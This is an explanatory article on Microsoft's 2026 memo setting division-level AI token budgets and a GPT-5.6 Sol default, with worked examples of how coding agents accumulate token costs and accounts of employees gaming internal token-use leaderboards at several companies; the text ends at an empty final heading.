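# Microsoft's August 2026 curbs on employee AI spending and its switch to GPT-5.6 Sol

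## What the August 2026 memo said

In early August 2026, Jay Parikh, an executive vice president at Microsoft, sent employees a memo about their use of AI at work and its cost. He told them that the company did not want them to use as much AI as possible, and that it would manage AI spending as it manages its other important resources. He also made GPT-5.6, a model from Microsoft's long-standing partner OpenAI, the standard choice for internal work. The news site 404 Media made the memo public on 4 August in *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*, which described Microsoft as one of the last major companies to rein in its employees' AI bills.

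Parikh, who asked engineers to watch their AI use, runs CoreAI, the division that builds Microsoft's tools for programmers. He is therefore also responsible for the product through which the engineers do much of that work with AI. He joined Microsoft in October 2024, having been Meta's global head of engineering and chief executive of the security firm Lacework, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, chose him to lead the new division in January 2025. IT之家's *微软要求开发人员优先使用OpenAI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC story about the memo, lists among CoreAI's products GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and Visual Studio and Visual Studio Code, two programs for writing it. A January 2025 news report, reproduced in techyes' *Microsoft ai engineering group coreai jay parikh*, adds Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service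 for building AI applications.

That product is GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant that offers models from several companies. The default model is the one Copilot uses unless the engineer picks another. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and their suppliers bill by the token. A coding agent uses many more tokens than a single chatbot question does, because it carries out a programming task through a long series of calls to a model, reading files, running commands and editing code.

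Tokenmaxxing means using as many tokens as possible. The word copies internet coinages such as "gymmaxxing" and "looksmaxxing", as 听雨 (2026) explains in *微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负*, and people use it in two ways. The analyst Allen (2026), in *The AI Gold Rush Is Giving Way to AI Economics*, uses it to mean using tokens freely to get the most out of a model, which may be extravagant but is intended to help the work. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, described developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies deliberately wasting tokens because their employers counted AI use and the developers treated the count as a target. In the passages that reached the press, Parikh did not specify which meaning he intended.

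### The memo's points

TechRadar's *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* contains the longest quotations. In the first, Parikh assumed that engineers would keep using Copilot more and did not ask anyone to slow down. He did say that "we all need to be aware of how we consume tokens".

Parikh then wrote, "Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for," which both 404 Media and TechRadar used as a headline. He wanted staff to focus on "maximizing outcomes that move the needle for our customers and our business". In the quoted passages, he gave no example of such an outcome and no way to measure one. This omission matters because a company can count tokens exactly and automatically, while the value of software takes judgement to assess and often months to appear.

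His third point moved from advice to administration. He wrote that Microsoft was revising its guidance for staff and managing its spending on tokens with "the same discipline we apply to every other critical resource". A separate document gives the details, including budget targets for each division.

The fourth point was the new default model, which Parikh justified as a way to "get greater value from our token investment". According to CNBC's account, as relayed by IT之家, he asked staff to keep GPT-5.6 Sol as their default in GitHub Copilot and to use it in the great majority of cases. He argued that sending more internal work to OpenAI's models would get more out of the company's token spending. He added that CoreAI would change its defaults as models and products changed.

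Several outlets describe the new default as cheaper, including TechRadar, ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* and TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*. None of these three puts "cheaper" in quotation marks, so the word may be the reporters' and not Parikh's. CNBC's headline, preserved in WorldPing's *Microsoft AI exec tells developers to default to OpenAI's top model*, gives a different impression, because customers don't usually choose a company's top model to save money.

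Parikh also tried to avoid giving the impression that Microsoft was losing enthusiasm for AI. TechRadar reported that he did not want to impair the company's progress towards becoming "AI-first", while ITPro reported that the company was already "AI-first" and that the changes did not alter its approach. The accounts differ slightly, and 404 Media's wording, that Microsoft "still wants to be" such a company, is closer to TechRadar's. Nadella had already used the term when he set up CoreAI, speaking of an "AI-first app stack".

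Parikh described the aim as "more impact per token" and wrote, "We are not optimizing for fewer tokens."

Read literally, impact per token is results divided by tokens. An engineer can improve it by tripling her useful output while doubling her token use, or by producing the same output with half the tokens. But suppose returns diminish, so that the first million tokens an agent uses on a task yield most of the useful work and the second million add only some polish. Impact per token is then highest if the engineer stops after the first million, even if the polish would have been worth its price. According to 听雨, Nadella had proposed a different rule on a podcast in June, that the marginal gain in productivity has to match the marginal cost of the tokens. Under that rule, the engineer continues as long as the next batch of tokens is worth more than it costs, even if impact per token falls.

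Parikh was probably writing a slogan rather than a formula, and similar language was already in use at Microsoft. Six days before the memo became public, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the company's own model-building arm, asked in *Optimizing the frontier* (2026) how to get the best performance "per token invested" and the best customer outcome "per dollar invested". He posed these as a single question, but the two measures can give different results because a token from one model may cost several times as much as a token from another. An engineer who moves a routine job to a cheaper model may use more tokens and still spend less.

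### The guidelines behind the link

Parikh's email linked to updated internal guidelines for using Copilot, which are the source of some of the best-known details. According to TechRadar, the guidelines say that Microsoft's divisions have had an "AI token budget target" since July 2026, that employees can track their own spending, and that many engineers use between hundreds and a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens a month. ITPro also distinguishes the memo from what it calls a usage guide. TNW does not distinguish between them, and it credits Parikh's email with creating the budgets, which it calls a cap.

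The budget targets had been in force for about a month when Parikh wrote the memo, so it was a senior executive's explanation of an existing policy to the people it affected. The guidelines refer to Microsoft's divisions in general, not only the one Parikh leads. 听雨 also reports that Microsoft may impose more restrictions depending on what its monitoring shows, but does not indicate which of the two documents this comes from.

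### How the text became known

An anonymous Microsoft employee shared the email with 404 Media, according to TNW. The employee called the budgets "the ultimate admission" that Microsoft could not afford to let its own staff use its AI products without limits. The employee's low opinion of the policy is a reason to be cautious about this interpretation, but much less so about the quotations from the email.

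TechRadar, ITPro, TNW and Allen worked from 404 Media's report, so their agreement does not independently confirm the memo's wording. ITPro also misprints "not" as "now" in the key sentence, which reverses Parikh's meaning. CNBC's reporter may have seen the memo, because CNBC's 5 August story gave a fuller version of the argument for OpenAI's models than TechRadar quoted, but that passage could also have come from 404 Media.

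The accounts differ on who received the email. 404 Media's headline uses "engineers", TechRadar and TNW use "employees", and IT之家 refers to developers working on AI coding projects. The email's date is also slightly uncertain. IT之家, following CNBC, places it in the same week as the coverage, which would mean Monday 3 August or Tuesday 4 August, the day 404 Media published its story.

Early coverage also left some confusion about the model. The outlets that followed 404 Media wrote only of "GPT-5.6", which is the name of a family. GitHub (2026) added three versions to Copilot in July: Sol for the most demanding work, Terra for everyday coding and Luna as the cheapest. Readers who saw only that Microsoft had switched to a cheaper GPT-5.6 model could reasonably have guessed Luna. According to IT之家, CNBC specified Sol in its story a day after the first report.

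Microsoft declined to comment when ITPro asked whether 404 Media's report was true. But according to IT之家, a spokesperson confirmed to CNBC that GPT-5.6 Sol was the default for GitHub Copilot inside Microsoft. The spokesperson said the company regularly revises such defaults to balance performance against efficient use of resources, and that engineers can switch to another model at any time. The evidence for the budget targets and Parikh's remarks about tokenmaxxing still comes only from the leaked documents.

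### Timeline

- March 2026: Employees at Meta, OpenAI and other companies compete on internal rankings of token use, 听雨 reports.
- April 2026: GitHub introduces usage-based billing for Copilot, by ITPro's account.
- May 2026: Microsoft cancels most licences for Claude Code, a rival coding agent from Anthropic, in its Experiences and Devices group, according to TNW.
- 13 June 2026: Nadella's description of tokenmaxxing as addictive reaches the press through Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"*.
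- 30 June 2026: Microsoft's deadline for engineers to stop using Claude Code arrives, TechRadar reports.
- July 2026: The divisional budget targets take effect.
- 7 July 2026: Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, relays a report that Microsoft is turning to its own models to cut costs.
- 9 July 2026: GitHub adds the GPT-5.6 family to Copilot.
- 28 July 2026: ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) appears.
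- 29 July 2026: Suleyman names token efficiency as the industry's next big focus.
- 4 August 2026: 404 Media publishes its report on Parikh's memo.
- 5 August 2026: CNBC reports Microsoft's confirmation of the new default model.
- 30 August 2026: Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*, relays Business Insider's leak of a spreadsheet of employees' AI spending.
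- 29 September 2026: GitHub (2026) adds a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to Copilot.
- 19 November 2026: Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, covers Microsoft's presentation of its own coding model MAI Code 2.
- 22 November 2026: KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* reports that GitHub is withdrawing ten models from Copilot between 16 November and 18 December.

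## How a coding agent runs up a bill

An engineer can ask a coding agent in one sentence to fix a bug, and the agent may send a model several million tokens before it finishes. Most of those tokens repeat text it has already sent.

### From one request to many calls

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the process for Codex CLI, the command-line coding agent made by OpenAI, where Bolin is an engineer. It runs as follows:

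1. The agent's software, on the engineer's computer, puts together a prompt. This contains standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, details such as the current folder, and the engineer's request.
2. The software sends the prompt to the model, which runs on the supplier's servers.
3. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run the tests.
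4. If the model has requested a tool, the software runs it and adds both the request and the result to the end of the prompt.
5. The software sends the whole prompt, now longer, back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

One request from the engineer can lead to hundreds of tool calls. If she replies, a new cycle begins with the entire earlier conversation in the prompt.

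The software sends everything again because the model retains nothing from the previous call. To work out why a test failed, the model needs the original request, the file it edited and the error message, all of which must be in the context, the text sent with each call. OpenAI lets software refer back to an earlier response instead of sending it again, but Codex doesn't use this option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to support customers who don't let OpenAI store their data. The option would mostly save network traffic, which costs much less than running the model.

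Like Codex, the OpenHands agent studied in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) carries its full history from each call to the next.

### What a task costs

Suppliers charge separately for input, the text that goes into the model, and output, the text that the model writes. Output costs more per token because the model has to produce it one token at a time. Input that the model has recently processed is called cached input, and it costs much less. The price of a task is therefore:

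cost = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

Some suppliers, including Anthropic, also charge separately for putting text into the cache, which the formula leaves out.

Suppose an agent makes 40 calls to finish a task. Its context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 3,000 with each call. The model writes 1,000 of those 3,000 tokens, which become input to the next call, and the other 2,000 are file contents, test results and so on. Assume that input costs $2 per million tokens and output costs $10. These prices are illustrative and aren't those of GPT-5.6 Sol or any other particular model.

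The starting context accounts for 40 × 20,000 = 800,000 input tokens. The growth adds 3,000 tokens to the second call, 6,000 to the third and so on up to 117,000 in the last, for a total of 2.34 million. Together, these 3.14 million input tokens cost $6.28. The 40,000 output tokens add $0.40, so the task costs $6.68 without caching.

But only 137,000 of the input tokens are new: the original 20,000 and 39 additions of 3,000 each. With repeated input at a tenth of the normal price, the new input costs $0.27, the repeated input $0.60 and the output $0.40, for a total of about $1.27.

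| | 40 calls | 80 calls |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 137,000 | 257,000 |
| Repeated input tokens | 3,003,000 | 10,823,000 |
| Output tokens | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Cost without caching | $6.68 | $22.96 |
| Cost with caching | $1.27 | $3.48 |

Doubling the number of calls multiplies the cost by 3.4 without caching and by 2.7 with it. Later calls cost more because each one includes everything that came before. Over n calls, this growing context adds 3,000 × n(n − 1)/2 input tokens, a total that roughly quadruples when n doubles.

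Caching lowers the bill, but the charge for repeated text still grows faster than the number of calls. The supplier stores the results of processing earlier text and reuses them, so the model does full work only on new text. Bolin describes this as turning quadratic work into linear work. The customer, however, pays the discounted price for every repeated token in every call, and in the example this charge rises from $0.60 to $2.16 when the calls double. The discount is realistic, since *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026), a guide for programmers, puts the saving on input at up to 90%.

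Measurements by Bai and colleagues fit this pattern. They broke down the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, on 500 programming problems. Cached input was the largest expense at every stage, from planning to the final checks, even though each cached token was cheap.

The discount is also easy to lose. It applies only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so Codex adds new material at the end and avoids editing what is already there. Changing the available tools or the model partway through a conversation breaks the match. In the example, an engineer who switched models just before the fortieth call would pay about 27 cents for that call's input instead of 3 cents, if both models had the same prices. Microsoft's staff can leave the default model whenever they like, but switching to a cheaper one late in a long task may save less than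 they would expect from the price list.

Agents can also shorten the context. When a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a summary. If the agent in the example cut its context back to 20,000 tokens after 40 calls, 80 calls would cost about $2.55 instead of $3.48, not counting the summary. The agent may have to reread files if the summary left out a detail it needs.

### Why the cost is hard to predict

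On real tasks, token use doesn't grow by a steady 3,000 per call. Bai and colleagues ran eight models, all from 2025, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, and gave each model four attempts at every problem. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens on a problem as a typical chatbot conversation about code. On average, the most expensive of the four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), which used problems from the same set, found a much smaller spread, 1.34 times, between identical runs. None of the task descriptions tested changed that spread.

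People are not good at judging the cost in advance either. Bai and colleagues found only a modest correlation between experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a programmer and the tokens used (0.32, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking). About 7% of the problems that experts put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they put at over an hour. The models did little better at forecasting their own token use. Their forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual figures and were consistently too low.

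Spending more didn't reliably improve the result either. Success rates rose a little between the cheapest attempt at a problem and the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents kept opening and editing the same files. They also tended to use more tokens on problems that no model solved, probably because they couldn't detect when to stop, and the customer pays for failed attempts too.

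Token use depended heavily on the model. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-5. Newer models have replaced both, so the ranking is out of date, but a model with a higher price per token can still cost less overall if it uses far fewer tokens.

One engineer's bill for one task is therefore weak evidence of waste. Chance affects a large division's monthly total less, because expensive and cheap runs partly cancel out.

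### Why bills rise while prices fall

A bill is the price per token times the number of tokens used, so it rises whenever use grows faster than the price falls. Nicholas Arcolano, head of research at Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineers, said that token use per developer had risen about 18.6 times in nine months. Prices would have to fall by about 95% in that time to keep the bill level. The market research firm IDC (2026) cites data from a financial technology company showing that the average price customers paid per token fell by about half in a year.

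The average price per token can fall while the bill rises. In the worked example, the average is $0.40 per million tokens for 40 calls and $0.31 for 80, at the same list prices, because more of the agent's input comes from the cache. The bill for 80 calls is still 2.7 times as large. A fall in an average that includes cached tokens may therefore partly reflect longer agent sessions.

Customers also switch to better models as they come out. According to Fortune (2026), token prices jumped when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and when OpenAI launched Sol in July, then came down again. By September OpenAI had cut the price of Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80%, but that doesn't lower the bill for an engineer who uses Sol.

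The research firm Gartner predicts that running a very large model will cost AI companies almost 90% less in 2030 than in 2025 (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*), but it doesn't expect suppliers to pass on the whole saving. In a separate forecast, Gartner (2026) expects the cost of running AI for each agent task to rise more than fivefold through 2028, as companies use cheaper tokens for more complicated work.

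### Two doubtful statistics

Coverage of corporate AI spending often reports that token prices have fallen by about 98% since late 2022 and that companies' AI bills have tripled. The Next Web (TNW) cited both figures in its story on Parikh's memo.

In June 2026, The Next Web's *Token prices fell 98%. Enterprise AI bills tripled* calculated the 98% from the price of performance equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which it put at $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and about $0.40 by then. Introl's *Inference Unit Economics* (2025), a post by a company that installs AI hardware, gives the same two prices and cites the research group Epoch AI. But in Epoch AI's data, $20 was the November 2022 price of GPT-3.5, a weaker model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 at $37.50. By February 2025, a model that matched it on a broad test of knowledge cost $0.18, a fall of 99.5%.

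Prices have fallen by more than 98% on that test, but the popular figure compares the price of one model with the performance of another. It also measures the cost of matching a model from early 2023, which is not what companies buy for their programmers in 2026. Others report similar percentages from different starting dates. The venture capital firm a16z reported a 62-fold fall from March 2023, or about 98%, while an adviser quoted in TechNewsWorld's *AI Costs Continue to Rise Despite Falling Token Prices* dates a 98% fall from early 2024.

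The claim that bills tripled has less support. The Next Web bases it on an estimated 320% rise, which it attributes to "multiple industry analyses" without naming any. A 320% rise would mean bills had more than quadrupled. The article also says the average company's AI budget grew from $1.2 million in 2024 to $7 million in 2026, nearly a sixfold increase. Quimby's *AI's $700B Subsidy Clock Is Ticking* also gives the 320% figure without a source, and applies it to the total spending of all companies.

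The 320% figure may come from an estimate by Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, 3.2 times the $11.5 billion they spent in 2024. Someone may have turned "3.2 times" into "320%", though no source confirms this. The estimate covers the whole market, including companies that had just started buying AI, so it can't show what happened to a typical company's bill. The tripling is best left out of any explanation of Microsoft's decision.

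### How Copilot began charging by the token

Until June 2026, GitHub sold Copilot with a monthly allowance of "premium requests", so a quick question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the customer the same amount. GitHub (2026) announced the end of this arrangement in *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing*, explaining that Copilot had grown from an assistant inside a code editor into a product that runs long agent sessions, and that GitHub had been absorbing much of the rising cost. The arithmetic of agent sessions supports this explanation, although GitHub had an obvious interest in giving it while raising its charges.

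GitHub announced the new billing on 27 April, according to VibeCodeHQ's *GitHub Copilot Is Replacing Premium Requests with AI Credits on June 1*, and it took effect on 1 June. ITPro's April date for the scheme is therefore the date of the announcement. Customers with annual individual plans kept the old system until their plans ran out.

The new unit is the AI credit, worth one US cent. According to GitHub's *How model pricing works*, the company counts input, cached and output tokens, prices each kind at the model's published rate, as in the formula above, and converts the total into credits. Code completions, which finish a line as the programmer types, and suggestions for the next edit still use no credits. Automated code reviews use both credits and minutes on GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automated jobs.

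Subscription prices stayed the same. A Business licence costs $19 per user per month and includes $19 of credits, while an Enterprise licence costs $39 and includes $39. GitHub raised the included amounts to $30 and $70 for June, July and August. With caching, the 40-call task would use about 127 credits, so the normal Business allowance would cover about 15 such tasks a month. An engineer who ran ten every working day would use about $255 of tokens in a month of 20 working days, or about $700 if each task took 80 calls. An engineer can therefore run up a bill in the hundreds of dollars, like those in Microsoft's guidelines, without wasting tokens on purpose.

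GitHub softened the change for employers by letting them pool credits across their users, so that heavy users can use the credits light users don't need. Administrators can set budgets for the whole company, for a cost centre or for one user. Once the pool is empty, the employer can either pay the published rates for more or stop further use. Previously, a user who ran out of premium requests could continue on a cheaper model, but GitHub removed that option.

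### What a reported dollar means

The statement that a Microsoft employee spent $1,000 on AI in a month could refer to three different amounts.

The list price is what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens at published rates. It is the easiest amount to calculate, since it needs only a token count and a price list, and it allows fair comparisons between employees who use the same models. But Microsoft doesn't necessarily pay that amount to anyone.

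An internal transfer price is what one part of a company charges another. CoreAI might, for instance, charge the Windows division for using Copilot. The company can set this price at any level, perhaps low to encourage use or high to discourage it. The charge moves money from one division's budget to another's without changing the company's total.

Microsoft's actual cost of running the model includes electricity, wear on the chips, a share of the cost of the data centre and any payment to the model's developer. An extra task costs little more than the electricity if the chips would otherwise stand idle, but if paying customers are waiting for them, Microsoft also loses the income it could have earned.

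These amounts can differ widely. In an invented example, an employee's tokens have a list price of $1,000, her division pays $600 for them internally, and Microsoft spends $300 to provide them. Her manager could correctly tell her that she used $1,000 of tokens at list price, but cutting her use to zero would save the company only $300. If a new model had a higher list price but cost Microsoft less to run, switching to it could raise the first amount and lower the last.

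ITPro quotes Microsoft's guidelines on what engineers spend, and TNW mentions an internal dashboard, but neither explains how the company converts tokens into dollars. It most likely uses list prices, because Copilot already calculates customers' use that way and Microsoft would need no separate system for its own staff. If so, the amounts that engineers see may be well above what their work costs the company.

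## How Microsoft rewarded heavy use, and what staff spent

Microsoft managers had been pressing employees to use AI since at least 2025, and since January 2026 the company had displayed the names of its heaviest users. But in August 2026, Parikh told staff that Microsoft didn't want them to use as many tokens as possible.

### Pressure to use AI

In 2025 Business Insider reported on a memo to Microsoft's developer division. The memo's author wrote that using AI was "no longer optional" and asked managers to consider it when they assessed an employee's performance. This summary comes from *Speed at all costs* (Niiranen, 2026), a page that Anthropic's model Claude researched and wrote at Niiranen's prompting. According to the page, the memo applied to that division alone, and some teams were only considering whether to use figures on AI use. The memo therefore isn't evidence of a company-wide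 rule.

Gergely reported that Microsoft had run an internal dashboard since January 2026 that ranked the heaviest token users company-wide. It was meant to encourage staff to use AI models and experiment with them, and by Gergely's account it started well. Microsoft also tracked how much employees used AI and what share of their code it wrote.

One Microsoft engineer admitted to Gergely that they used tokens purely to raise these figures. The engineer asked AI about code that the documentation already explained, although this took ten times as long as looking it up. They had AI build prototypes of features they never intended to work on, then threw them away. They also gave the agent jobs they could have done much faster by hand, and watched it fail.

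The engineer was fairly new at Microsoft, worried about job security and didn't want to be seen as someone who "uses too little AI", but wasn't trying to top the ranking. That motive would remain even without a list of top users, as long as managers could still see everyone's figures. Gergely describes Microsoft as engaged in "full-force tokenmaxxing" but quotes only this one engineer there. The engineer's account is enough to explain how the pressure worked, but not to establish how many people gave in to it.

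### Why the ranking stopped measuring work

Token use was a reasonable measure at first, because a low count identified engineers who hadn't tried coding agents. But the count is useful only while people use tokens for the sake of their work. Once they believe a manager will judge them by the count, they have a reason to raise it in whatever way takes the least effort. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

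Coding agents let engineers use many tokens with very little effort. In the earlier worked example, an 80-call task used about 11 million tokens. An engineer can start such a task with one sentence, ignore the result and still rank above a colleague who spent the day on a hard problem and asked a model a few careful questions.

Gergely compares token counts with the older practice of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote. Programmers could inflate that number with repetitive or throwaway code, and the best programmers often solved problems with very little code. Tokens are arguably a worse measure, because lines of code are at least part of the product, while tokens are part of the cost of making it. A good engineer may use many tokens, but an engineer can also rise in the ranking because an agent is stuck and keeps using them.

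Distinguished engineers, who hold one of Microsoft's most senior technical grades, were among the top five in the company's ranking, although people at that level had generally written little code in the past. Vice presidents appeared in the top ten and top twenty, although they often spent most of the day in meetings.

This could be a good sign. An agent can work while its user sits in a meeting, so senior people with full calendars may have gained more from agents than anyone else. They may also have been setting an example, or using AI for documents rather than code. Someone would have to look at the work to find out which of these is true, because a vice president who has built a useful tool can have the same token count as one who has left an agent running for no useful purpose.

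### Rankings at other companies

Shopify, which makes online retail software, built a ranking of employees by token use in 2025, the first that Gergely knows of. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were doing. Shopify later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" so that people wouldn't compete to top it. It also cut off an employee's access when their spending jumped within a day, but the employee could restore it at once if the jump was deliberate. Thawar learned more by asking whose tokens cost the most apiece than by asking who had spent the most in total, because the people with expensive tokens were doing in-depth work.

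At Meta, an employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. It used data from more than 85,000 staff and listed the top 250, who competed for titles such as "Token Legend". Engineers told Gergely that the people at the top produced wasteful, throwaway work, and one linked some service outages to carelessly generated code. Meta took the ranking down almost immediately after the news site The Information described it. A long-serving engineer suspected that the real aim was to collect records of AI use for training Meta's next coding model, but had no proof.

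The Information reported that Meta used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, which Gergely estimates would cost $900 million at Anthropic's published prices. That is about $15 per million tokens, whereas the earlier worked example averaged at most $0.40 with caching. If Meta's count included cached input, as totals for coding agents usually do, $900 million is probably much too high. Even at five times the example's prices, the tokens would cost about $120 million. Gergely's other estimate, that Meta may have paid $100 million or more after discounts, is more plausible.

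Amazon's ranking, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity in Kiro, the company's developer platform. Some staff gave agents pointless tasks to climb the ranking, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

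Amazon closed KiroRank on 29 May 2026. The company told Fortune (2026) that employees had built the ranking, which was still a test version and had been used by only some staff. It also said that it tracks tokens to understand costs and discourages using them to measure a developer's productivity. Its official announcement said the ranking was closing because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. 404 Media reported that several employees suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. One admitted to cheating after managers said they weren't using AI enough, which is close to what the Microsoft engineer feared.

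Salesforce, which sells business software, went further and set a minimum. Gergely reports that an engineer there could see a spending target of $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another AI coding tool, and could also look up what any colleague had spent. Many developers checked their peers' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If enough people do this, the average rises, and anyone who wants to stay above it has to spend more, even if the amount of work hasn't changed.

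### Nadella's remarks in June

Nadella admitted to the habit in an interview reported in mid-June 2026. "I'm like a token-maxer too. So it is addictive," he said, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella admits he's a token-maxer, too*. He used the word to mean relying on frontier models, the most powerful available, for every task, rather than inflating a score. He argued that this wouldn't produce real economic growth and that people shouldn't waste frontier models on everyday problems. Okemwa presented the remarks as a message to Microsoft's staff.

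His advice about models follows from his rule that the last tokens bought should be worth what they cost, but it can be hard to apply. Suppose a routine fix costs $3 with a frontier model and $0.30 with a small one. If the small model fails one time in ten and the engineer then repeats the job with the frontier model, the average cost is $0.60, a saving of 80%. But if each failure also takes 15 minutes of the engineer's time, at $100 an hour, the average rises to $3.10 and the saving disappears. The right choice depends on how often the small model fails and how quickly someone notices, and engineers may not know either in advance.

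Less than two months after Nadella's remarks, Parikh asked employees to use GPT-5.6 Sol, itself a frontier model, for most work, leaving less to their judgement.

In the same interview, Nadella predicted that developers would stop writing code and instead oversee hundreds or thousands of agents, which would use a great many tokens, so he wasn't calling for less AI overall. His criticism was still sharper than anything from the companies that profit most directly from heavy use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in May that he was "excited" about tokenmaxxing startups. It also quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that something is wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 isn't using $250,000 in tokens. Microsoft also sells AI, but it has to provide it to its own 223,000 employees.

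### The pay spreadsheet

In late August 2026 Business Insider published figures on what some of those employees were spending. The figures came from a spreadsheet where Microsoft staff voluntarily share their raises, bonuses and stock awards. The spreadsheet had gained a column headed "AI $ Usage Per Month" during the year, and about 350 of the nearly 600 contributors in the United States had filled it in.

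The median for the 350 who reported their spending was about $300 over 28 days. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* lists medians for seven divisions and the highest figure for four of them.

| Division | Median over 28 days | Highest figure given |
|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | $975 | $16,000 |
| Security | $526 | $10,000 |
| Microsoft AI | $490 | – |
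| Cloud and AI | $325 | $15,000 |
| Experiences and Devices | $250 | – |
| Azure | $241 | – |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | $28,000 |

Parikh's own division, CoreAI, has the highest median, more than seven times that of Customer and Partner Solutions. The gap probably reflects differences in work more than thrift, since people who build programming tools are likely to use coding agents heavily. Landymore notes that some employees reported only tens of dollars while others, sometimes in the same department, reported more than $10,000.

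The median is plausible because it fits the monthly amounts in Microsoft's guidelines, and $300 would pay for about a dozen 40-call tasks every working day at the prices in the earlier example. Huang's standard of $250,000 a year comes to about $19,000 over 28 days, more than 60 times the median.

The $28,000 entry exceeds even Huang's standard, and it comes from the division with the lowest median. At the example's prices, it would pay for about 8,000 tasks of 80 calls each, or one every five minutes, day and night, for four weeks. Someone could reach that total by running many agents at once, running them in very long sessions or using a much more expensive model. TechRadar also says the figure may be a mistake. Typing two extra zeros would turn an ordinary $280 into $28,000.

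### What the figures can support

About 350 people, or 0.16% of Microsoft's workforce, would have been a large enough sample for most purposes if Microsoft had picked them at random. Their median spending would then very probably have fallen between the 45th and 55th percentiles for the whole company.

These employees chose whether to contribute, however. People with unusually good or bad outcomes have more reason to fill in a pay spreadsheet than people in the middle, as TNW's *Microsoft employees built their own pay spreadsheet, and it shows two companies* points out. About 250 contributors left the AI column blank. Some may not have known their figure. Others may have used no AI, and the median would be lower if they had entered zero. Heavy users may have been keener to report their figure out of pride, or more reluctant because it looked wasteful. The bias could run in either direction,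 and a larger spreadsheet filled in the same way wouldn't correct it.

The divisional medians are even less reliable. If the 350 entries were spread evenly, each division would have about 50, and the median of even a random sample that size could fall anywhere between about the 36th and 64th percentiles of the division. The gap between CoreAI and Customer and Partner Solutions is probably too large to be due to chance, but Experiences and Devices differs from Azure by only $9, which is too little to be meaningful.

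The amounts are uncertain too. Nobody outside Microsoft has checked them, and the company says its tool for tracking spending is still in early testing, according to TNW's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026). The column heading specifies a month, but the published figures cover 28 days, so some employees may have reported slightly different periods. The dollar figures probably reflect list prices, not Microsoft's own costs.

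Some coverage treated the figures as company-wide. TNW wrote that the "median Microsoft employee" spends ten times the $30 monthly price of a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, and Landymore called $300 the "company-wide median". Ynetnews' *$28,000 per employee in 28 days* says in its text that the data are neither official accounts nor a representative sample, but its headline presents the most extreme entry as an amount per employee.

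Multiplying the $300 median by 223,000 employees (about $67 million every 28 days) would not give a valid estimate of total spending even if the sample were perfect, because a total depends on the mean. The four highest figures in the table add up to $69,000. They add almost $200 to the mean for the 350 people, but the median would be the same if each were $1,000. The mean for the 350 must be at least about $340, since half of them reported $300 or more and four reported far more. It could be several times higher, depending on how many others spent thousands.

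### Did the $28,000 case cause the curbs?

Several outlets linked the largest entry to Parikh's memo. Edison wrote in *One Microsoft Employee Spent $28,000 on AI in 28 Days* that the spending had prompted the token budgets and the switch to GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRadar's headline placed the crackdown "after" the $28,000, and Landymore wrote that it was "perhaps no coincidence".

The order of publication doesn't support this. The budget targets took effect in July and the memo became public on 4 August, but these articles appeared between 26 and 30 August. Landymore also dates the memo to early August in the same article. The spending could have come earlier, and Microsoft could have learned about it by tracking its employees' token use. But nothing quoted from the memo or the guidelines refers to an individual case.

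The policy would also be an odd response to one employee's $28,000 bill. A manager could speak to that employee or limit the account, as Shopify does when spending jumps. Microsoft instead set targets for whole divisions and changed the default model for everyone. At the reported median, 93 users spend as much as that one employee, so in a division of thousands the typical user's habits and choice of model affect total spending far more.

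### Whether heavy use paid off

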